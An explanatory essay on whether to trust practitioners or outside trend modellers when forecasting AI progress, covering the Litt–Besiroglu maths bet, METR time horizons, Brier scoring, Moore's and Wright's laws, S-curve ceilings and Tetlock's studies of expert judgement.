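# When AI forecasts should defer to practitioners, and when to outsiders who model trends

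## Who are the two kinds of forecaster, and what does it mean to defer to one?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from people who work in the field the forecast is about and from outsiders who extend a series of measurements, such as test scores, into the future. The two groups often disagree, and most readers cannot check either side's reasoning, so they have to decide whom to believe.

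In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave the AI researcher and entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently write a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt conceded in August 2026, before any AI had formally met the terms, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

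Besiroglu put up $250 against Litt's $750, so the bet is fair if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding. Litt presumably thought the chance was lower and Besiroglu thought it was higher, but their estimates could have been close. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the other terms: up to $100,000 of computing per paper, no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt as the judge.

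### The person and the method

A *practitioner* works in the field a forecast is about. A *trend modeller* forecasts by fitting a measured series and extending it, and may know the field well or hardly at all. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the winning team recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions, and each year named the best 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the next year, so luck cannot explain most of their success.

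The tournament selected superforecasters for accuracy, whatever their method. Some extrapolate trends from data, but much of their work is reading, arguing and adjusting by judgement, so the common view of them as trend modellers is inaccurate.

One forecaster can be both a practitioner and a trend modeller, because the first term describes a person and the second a method. Ajeya Cotra, for example, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability. In January 2026 the longest time horizon at 50% reliability was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little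 under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent growth looked faster.

Litt used the other method. In a July 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quoted, he did not use a series of measurements but listed the probable obstacles to AI doing research mathematics: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards, and a lack of training data.

The same split appears outside the field. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd published numbers for where AI would be by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged about three of them on track and three or four too slow. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from how AI performs in everyday research work at OpenAI and Google. The tasks AI could manage there at 80% success were 33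 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's measurements implied.

| | Extends a trend | Reasons from details |
|---|---|---|
| **Works in the field** | Cotra, forecasting METR's time horizon | Litt, listing the obstacles to AI mathematics |
| **Outside the field** | Todd, projecting AI capabilities to the end of 2026 | Naam, on how AI performs inside companies |

These are rough placements. Cotra nudged the trend by judgement, and Naam leans on measurements too.

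Many famous comparisons are between opposite corners of this table, with a practitioner who reasons from details on one side and an outsider who extends a trend on the other. If the outsider wins, extending the trend may have been the better method, in which case the practitioner would have done as well by using it. It may also be that working in a field distorts people's judgement of it, whatever method they use. Only a comparison that holds either the person or the method fixed can separate these explanations.

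With AI there is a further complication, which is that at least three groups can claim to work in the field:

- AI researchers
- employees of AI companies, their founders and leaders included
- workers in a field that AI is entering, such as mathematicians or programmers

The bet was in fact between two practitioners. Litt works in a field that AI is entering, and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. AI researchers as a group were very cautious on a related question. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

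Profession does not always matter this much. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks answered the same questions in the same weeks. Many of LEAP's "experts" are therefore not AI practitioners in any of the three senses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between these groups, though individuals differed a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. Most job titles are therefore little help in predicting someone's forecast, though running an AI company seems to be an exception.

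### The inside view and the outside view

The terms *inside view* and *outside view* come from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles, and a scenario of how things will go. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that the inside view anchors people on their plans and makes their forecasts too optimistic.

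Their example, reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a project in Israel that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone on the team to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall other teams that had started from nothing and reached the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Asked how this team compared with those, he said it was slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

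The practitioner first wrote down an answer within the range of 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman put the question differently, the practitioner gave the range that turned out to be right, and he had known about the other teams all along. Because the same person gave both answers with the same knowledge, the story is a cleaner comparison of methods than most contests between experts and outsiders, though it is a single anecdote told by people with a theory to illustrate.

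Collins, in *The outside view*, describes this kind of forecast as a very simple model that takes the typical outcome of similar cases and, in its simplest version, uses that number as the forecast. Planners use it for large projects, and the American Planning Association has encouraged them to add it to their traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Extending a trend is similar, but a trend modeller draws on earlier values of the same series, while the curriculum expert drew on other projects.

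The forecast then depends on which cases count as similar. The curriculum project could be classed with new curricula, textbooks, committee work, or projects by professors with other jobs, and each class has its own average. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and the outside view doesn't solve it. In Kahneman's story, it took a practitioner to supply a sensible class and its numbers. Trend modellers face the same problem when they choose which stretch of the past is relevant. In early 2025, Todd writes, nobody could tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older, slower rate. Todd's forecasts often assumed a rate between the two, which proved too slow because the faster trend held.

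Kokotajlo quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it "reference class tennis" when each side insists on its own set of similar cases. Yudkowsky concludes that forecasters who cannot agree on a class must go back to the inside view and argue about causes. Superforecasters more often combine several classes. The tournament gives this habit some support, because among the techniques that trained forecasters reported using, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo notes, however, that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier. The questions also rarely looked more than a year ahead, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of AI in 2040.

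### What deferring means

To *defer* to a source is to adopt its forecast in place of one's own, or to give it nearly all the weight. Suppose a reader thinks an event is 20% likely and a source puts it at 60%. The reader's forecast stays at 20% if they give the source no weight, and moves to 40% with equal weight, 56% with nine-tenths, and 60% with full weight. Only the last two count as deferring, and a reader can take a source seriously while giving it much less weight.

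Deferring to a forecaster is different from changing one's mind on the evidence, as Litt did. He wrote in February 2026 that he expected to lose the bet (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026), and he conceded after OpenAI announced on August 1 that its Astra model had produced significant new results on long-standing problems. Deferring to Besiroglu would have meant adopting his forecast in March 2025, before those results existed. Deference is useful before such evidence arrives, which is also when it is hardest to justify.

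A reader can also accept a practitioner's facts and reject the forecast. Litt told Be Giant that the models still lack many of the skills a human mathematician uses. His error was partly in thinking that the models needed those skills. They have so much knowledge, and are so strong in other respects, that they can often succeed without them.

### Keeping score

How much weight a source deserves depends on its record, and judging a record requires a scoring rule. One consideration is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, in which forecasts generally matched event rates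 but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But calibration is not enough, because someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling the cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen, and 40% to one that does not:

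$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2+(0.7-1)^2+(0.4-0)^2}{3}=\frac{0.01+0.09+0.16}{3}\approx 0.087$$

Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A bolder forecaster who gave the same three events 99%, 95% and 95% would score about 0.30, worse than the coin-flipper, because the single confident miss costs 0.90 before averaging. (IARPA's tournament used an older version of the score that doubles every figure, so the 0.14 that Kokotajlo gives for the best superforecaster of the second year is 0.07 on this scale.)

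One question is little evidence of who forecasts better. On Litt and Besiroglu's bet, a forecast of 25% will score 0.56 if AI meets the terms by 2030 and 0.06 if it does not. A public prediction market that Besiroglu opened on the same question has stood at 63%, which would score 0.14 or 0.40, so one forecast will look much worse than the other whatever happens. The comparison would also be unfair to Litt, because the market's traders could keep revising their figure after he had fixed his odds.

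A fair comparison therefore needs both sides to answer the same questions on the same dates. The questions must match because they differ so much in difficulty. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored superforecasters and domain experts on one set of 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. Even a few weeks' difference in dates can matter. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, against a starting value of 1.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the predicted rise had already happened before the last three days of the survey.

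The comparison must also combine each side's forecasts in the same way, since pooling alone can change the result. In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters competed with AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind. The same problem arises when comparing one person's forecast with a panel's median. Todd's prediction of six hours on the time horizon question looks good when most expected about three, but a large panel probably contains other people who said six.

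Both kinds of forecaster should be compared with a simple baseline. Kokotajlo recounts that in an earlier tournament, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, every group of human experts did worse than plain extrapolation of each case's own trend. LEAP's question allows the same check. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to a little under four hours by the end of December, slightly above the median forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters.

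## How does a trend forecast work, and what makes it fail?

Extending METR's time horizon from 1.5 hours to a little under four took only simple arithmetic and the assumption that past growth would continue. The result is a single number with no estimate of how far off it might be. Most research on estimating forecast error concerns technology costs, because some cost records span decades and researchers have been able to check thousands of forecasts against what happened.

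### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, *Moore's law* holds that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is today's cost, $p_t$ is the cost $t$ years from now, and $\mu$ is the *drift*, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. For something that grows, like the time horizon, the drift is positive.

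*Wright's law* goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles:

$$p = p_1\,x^{-w}$$

In this formula, $x$ is cumulative production, $p_1$ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $w$ at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cut their price by about 23%.

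A forecaster using Moore's law assumes only that progress will keep its pace, but one using Wright's law also has to predict production. If production grows steadily, the two laws give nearly the same forecast. For example, cumulative production of solar modules grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms. Multiplying that by 0.38, the Wright's law exponent for solar modules, gives 0.121, which is almost exactly the yearly decline in log price that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

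Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth.

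The difference could be much larger for policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait. The correlation between production and cost is well established, but the direction of causation is not, because cheaper products also sell more.

### From a trend line to a range

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with stated odds. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a *random walk with drift*:

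$$y_i = y_{i-1} + \mu + n_i$$

In each year $i$, the log cost moves by the drift plus a random shock $n_i$, whose typical size (its standard deviation) is $K$. In this random walk, the effect of a shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. The more traditional method fits a straight line through the log costs, which treats every bad year as a temporary departure from the line. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short periods.

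The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes in log cost. The intermediate values cancel, so the estimate is the latest log cost minus the log cost $m$ years earlier, all divided by $m$. The central forecast for $t$ years ahead is the latest log cost plus $t$ times the estimated drift, so an unusual year at either end of the $m$-year period changes the slope of the whole forecast.

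This forecast can miss for two reasons. One is that new shocks accumulate. If they are independent, their variances add up, which contributes $K^2t$. The other is that the estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, because it is an average of $m$ noisy changes and has a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so after $t$ years it is $t$ times as large and its variance is $t^2$ times as large. The total is:

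$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

New shocks matter more than the misjudged drift until the forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back. METR's series begins in 2019, so it offers about seven yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, $t^2/m$ is about 14 and $t$ is 10, so even if the process were perfectly steady, uncertainty about the growth rate would matter more than future shocks.

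For a technology with a drift of −0.10, a $K$ of 0.15, and 30 yearly changes on record, the central forecast ten years ahead is $e^{-1}$, or about 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.55 in logarithms. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, a factor of about 2.9, so it runs from 13% to 108% of today's cost. Even after 30 years of fairly steady decline, the forecaster can't quite rule out a decade with no progress. With only five yearly changes on record, the factor would be about 5, and somewhat more in practice, because five changes are also too few to estimate $K$ precisely.

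That calculation treats the shocks as independent, but in real cost data a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by making each year's shock a fresh disturbance plus a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's:

$$n_i = v_i + \theta\,v_{i-1}$$

They set $\theta$ at 0.63. With that value, a disturbance moves the cost by 1.63 times its original size over two years, and over long periods the error variance grows by a factor of roughly $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$, or 1.9. In the example, the central forecast doesn't change, but the range around it widens from a factor of 2.9 in either direction to about 4.2. The wider range runs from 9% to 156% of today's cost.

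The example's values are close to the ones they used for solar modules: a drift of −0.10, a $K$ of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, starting from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. These give a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to about $1.13, and a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, renewable costs have since mostly stayed inside the ranges this method gives.

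### Forecasting the past

To test whether such ranges are reliable, Farmer and Lafond ran *hindcasts*, which are forecasts of past periods that use only the data available beforehand. For each of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, they took six consecutive years of costs (five yearly changes), forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated $K$ for that technology so that they could pool steady series with volatile ones.

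The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. With $\theta$ at 0.63, they matched across nearly the whole 20 years. That match is weaker evidence because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. Averaging the values they estimated for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data. Still, one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit 20 forecast periods at once.

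Over the longest periods, actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Using more past data improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that most of these trends were stable. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On the fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.5, about that of transistors, has a $K$ of around 0.4. With that $K$ and independent shocks, the ten-year range in the example above becomes a factor of about 17 either way. If AI measures behave similarly, their fast trends are also among the least certain, but the hindcasts covered only costs and don't show whether they do.

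The hindcasts can't show how often a promising early decline in cost fails to last, because of how the sample was chosen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole recorded history, among them crude oil, corn, and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1980 could not have applied that test, because it uses data from later years. The method might still have forecast the 13 well enough, since a random walk can also describe a series with no trend.

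In an earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. They found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. In a follow-up, Lafond and colleagues put Wright's law into the random-walk framework and tested it on 51 technologies. It was again only slightly better than Moore's law, even though the hindcasts supplied the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

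The likely reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out fluctuations in output. In most of these industries, the total grew so steadily that it tracked time almost exactly. Telling the two laws apart requires an industry whose production fluctuates sharply, as it did in some industries during the Second World War. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that extra demand did push prices down, but that a plain exponential trend predicted about as well as Wright's law.

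### Why trends break

The ranges above allow for the ordinary surprises in the histories of 53 technologies. A forecaster can sometimes do better by looking at what is driving a particular series, because several kinds of failure have warning signs.

A falling cost can level off because part of it doesn't fall. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 falls by 10% a year and $10 never changes. The total falls by 9% in the first year. After 20 years it is about $21 and falls by only 5% a year, and after 40 years by about 1%. Wind power seems to be on this path. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its cost into parts and found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the remaining equipment, installation and permits had not become cheaper. They expect wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Fuel limits how far the cost of coal power can fall, because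 it makes up about 40% of the total in Farmer and Lafond's figures and the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. A rising measure can approach an upper limit in the same way.

A trend also depends on what drives it, and those drivers run out. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law for chips as many overlapping S-curves, each tracing one innovation that starts slowly, improves fast and levels off. The overall trend looks smooth and lasted because a new innovation was ready whenever an old one was exhausted. Extending such a trend therefore assumes that inventions nobody has made yet will arrive in time. That assumption held for decades in chips. AI's trends rest partly on growing computing power, which has limits of its own.

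Sometimes a trend changes direction, which statisticians call a *structural break*. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. The yearly cost of financing wind and solar projects fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020, but then interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Farmer and Lafond accept that their own data contain such breaks. They reply that the hindcasts include the resulting errors, and that the breaks were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is a good answer for someone who forecasts many technologies and cares about the average, but less reassuring for someone making a single forecast.

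Trend forecasts can also fail because of the choice of what to measure. People tend to publish data that show a clear trend. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, which plot cost against cumulative production, and they warn of a strong sample bias. They think the early finding that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production almost certainly reflects such a bias. If an analyst looks at 20 possible measures of progress and extends the smoothest, part of that smoothness is probably luck, and the estimated $K$ will be too small. What a measure represents can also change over time. A television today is much better than one from 1960, and a price can fall because competition has reduced profits, even if production costs haven't changed.

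Forecasts can also fail because the record is short. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces estimates from a dozen studies of how much the cost of onshore wind changes with each doubling. They range from a fall of 32% to a rise of 11%, partly because the studies cover different places and periods. Adding variables to the formula does not solve this, because with 15 or 20 data points an extra parameter mostly fits noise. One formula that Nagy and colleagues tested combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so poor that they removed it from the comparison.

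A forecaster can have the right learning rate and apply it to the wrong quantity. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show this with electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The expensive core of one type, known as PEM, costs about $600 per kilowatt. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts that cost by 20%, halving it takes about three doublings, which brings cumulative production to 8.6 times the starting amount. If PEM makers learn only from their own production, the starting amount is the roughly 1 gigawatt of PEM machines built so far, and buyers have to spend about $3 billion on these cores before the cost halves. If PEM makers and makers of the older type learn from each other, the starting amount is the 24 gigawatts of electrolysers of all kinds, and the spending needed is about $60 billion. Both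 calculations use the same 20% rate, and the cost data cannot yet show which is right, though someone who knows how the factories work might have a view.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Many forecasters allow for a ceiling by fitting an S-curve, which rises ever faster until its midpoint, then slows and levels off. Data from the early part of the curve contain little or no information about where it will level off, so this method may only look more cautious than extending an exponential.

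*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple family of curves, each of which grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow. The table shows three quantities that follow this rule, all starting at 1 and doubling every year at first.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
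| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| 7 | 87 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 100 | 807 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,772 |

The columns are identical for the first five years. More frequent or more precise measurements in those years would not help detect the slowdown, because it has not begun. In year 6 the lowest curve is 3% below the others, which ordinary noise could easily hide, and in year 7 it is 32% below.

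The most common S-curve, the *logistic*, is easier to forecast in theory. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so the slowdown begins immediately, and three perfectly accurate values are enough to work out the whole curve. But at 5% of the ceiling, the rate is only 5% lower than at the start, and real data are rarely clean enough to show that. Forecasters also don't usually know whether the process is logistic. If the early users of a product differ from the later ones, for example, data on the early users may be no guide to how many others will follow. A logistic formula would still produce a definite ceiling in that situation, but only because the formula assumes one.

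Curves fitted too early tend to underestimate the ceiling, putting the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In year 5 of the table, that would mean a ceiling of around 64, when the true ceiling could be 100 or 10,000. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also reports that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits, whatever software the analyst uses, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the slowdown sets in very early.

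Their main remedy is to use knowledge of the process. In one simulation, the true ceiling was 1, and they estimated it from five noisy readings taken before the midpoint. Over 500 runs, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it, although individual estimates varied widely. Knowing the ceiling itself helps more. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a test score cannot exceed 100%, but METR's time horizon has no such obvious maximum.

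To predict when a trend will stop, a forecaster needs to know where its ceiling is, not just that it has one. Oil forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since the Earth holds a finite amount of oil, but they did not know where that limit was. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising.

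## What makes a practitioner's forecast trustworthy?

Hubbert was a practitioner who knew from geology about a limit that the curve of past output could not have shown. People who work in a field often know things that its measurements leave out. Psychologists have studied when such experience leads to good judgement.

### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it develops only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for some cues to reliably precede some outcomes, and the person needs a lot of practice with prompt, clear feedback. They wrote the paper to settle a disagreement. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied intuitions that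 go right, such as those of fire commanders who notice that a building is about to collapse.

Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, partly from signs that the medical literature had not yet described. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, other traders would already have acted on it. The traders may still feel as sure as the nurses. People who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*).

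Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had used the same idea to explain why some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor. Those who found them poor had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour. Those who found them impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the thing under study is stable. Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think most professionals have it.

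Forecasting a new technology is a different task from building it. An AI researcher finds out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, but in a 40-year career could make and check only four ten-year forecasts in a row. The technology would also have changed greatly between the first and the last. Practitioners therefore get almost no feedback on their long-range forecasts, and their confidence in their daily work can easily carry over to those forecasts.

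The other condition, regularity, is easier to meet, at least for costs. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed that the costs of many technologies follow fairly steady trends. But a formula can exploit this regularity as well as a person, and usually more consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

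Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on. However, a formula is reliable only when there are enough similar cases and conditions stay the same, so a sudden change in those conditions can make it useless.

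These results concern quick judgements made from experience. A practitioner can also reason from a known mechanism. For example, an engineer can calculate that a bridge will hold without having seen other bridges fail. Such forecasts depend much less on a long history of feedback.

### Tetlock's experts

The largest early test of experts' forecasts was Tetlock's tournament of 1987 to 2003, reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *the dismal performance* (2010), Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected 82,361 predictions. On a typical question, experts rated from 0 to 10 how likely each of three outcomes was, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. If the total counts each rating separately, the experts answered about 27,000 questions.

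*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-third chance. The experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but simple extrapolation beat them, and elaborate statistical models beat them by much more.

Tetlock found that specialising in a region or subject added little to the accuracy of someone who was already a well-informed professional, though the undergraduates' scores suggest that general knowledge still mattered a good deal. Gavin Leech, who went back to the book for a later review of forecasting research, found that the "dilettantes" in the main comparison also had PhDs and were experts answering questions outside their own area. The comparison is easy to misread because Kahneman and Klein describe these non-specialists as untrained readers of newspapers, and Menand, in *EVERYBODY'S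 AN EXPERT*, quotes Tetlock's own remark that specialists are no better than "attentive readers of the New York Times".

The experts seem to have lost to extrapolation because they overrode weak regularities. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible because small accidents can redirect history. That can't be the whole explanation, since extrapolation could not have beaten the experts if nothing had been predictable. CXO Advisory's summary of the book reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that experts did this more than dilettantes. This may be because someone who knows a country well can think of more ways for its government to fall.

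The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which made it difficult for experts to beat chance. This is a fair defence of the experts when they are compared with the one-third rule, but not when they are compared with extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions.

Style of thinking separated the better experts from the worse ones, while years of experience and working in the relevant field did not. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, and *foxes*, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They also changed their minds more when a result surprised them, moving 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the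 evidence called for a drop from 80% to 30%, the typical fox would have ended up at about 50% and the typical hedgehog at about 70%.

The hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because their different big ideas led them to err in different directions and the errors partly cancelled. A panel of practitioners can therefore be worth trusting even if most of its members aren't, though their errors won't cancel if they all hold the same big idea.

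But foxes were worse at giving consistent probabilities to scenarios. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, and had them divide the question into detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine how almost anything might happen.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

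In November 2013, *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret data. Many people have since cited the figure as proof that superforecasters beat experts.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) examines the evidence for the claim that top forecasters outperform intelligence analysts. The source usually cited is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and colleagues. On 139 questions, the best method of the Good Judgment Project, which won the programme's forecasting tournament, scored 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, an error about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

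The two sides combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Good Judgment used a formula that gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The push makes sense because people who each hold only part of the evidence forecast cautiously, and the combined evidence may justify more confidence. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns 70% into about 84%. Goldstein's team also selected Good Judgment's formula after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

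Leech and Yagudin write in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that, in a fair comparison, the amateurs' advantage over the analysts was 10% and not statistically significant. In their earlier review, they note that a plain average of Good Judgment's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. So the same volunteers did worse than the analysts, slightly better, or better by a third, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

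The winning formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, accept in their reply that nobody has data comparing superforecasters directly with the analysts. They stand by the figure of 34.7% for their best methods and argue indirectly that superforecasters are better than the analysts. In the following year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the weighted formula, so if the formula beat the analysts the year before, superforecasters would probably have beaten them too. This is reasonable, but the questions differed between the two years, and failing to find a difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal.

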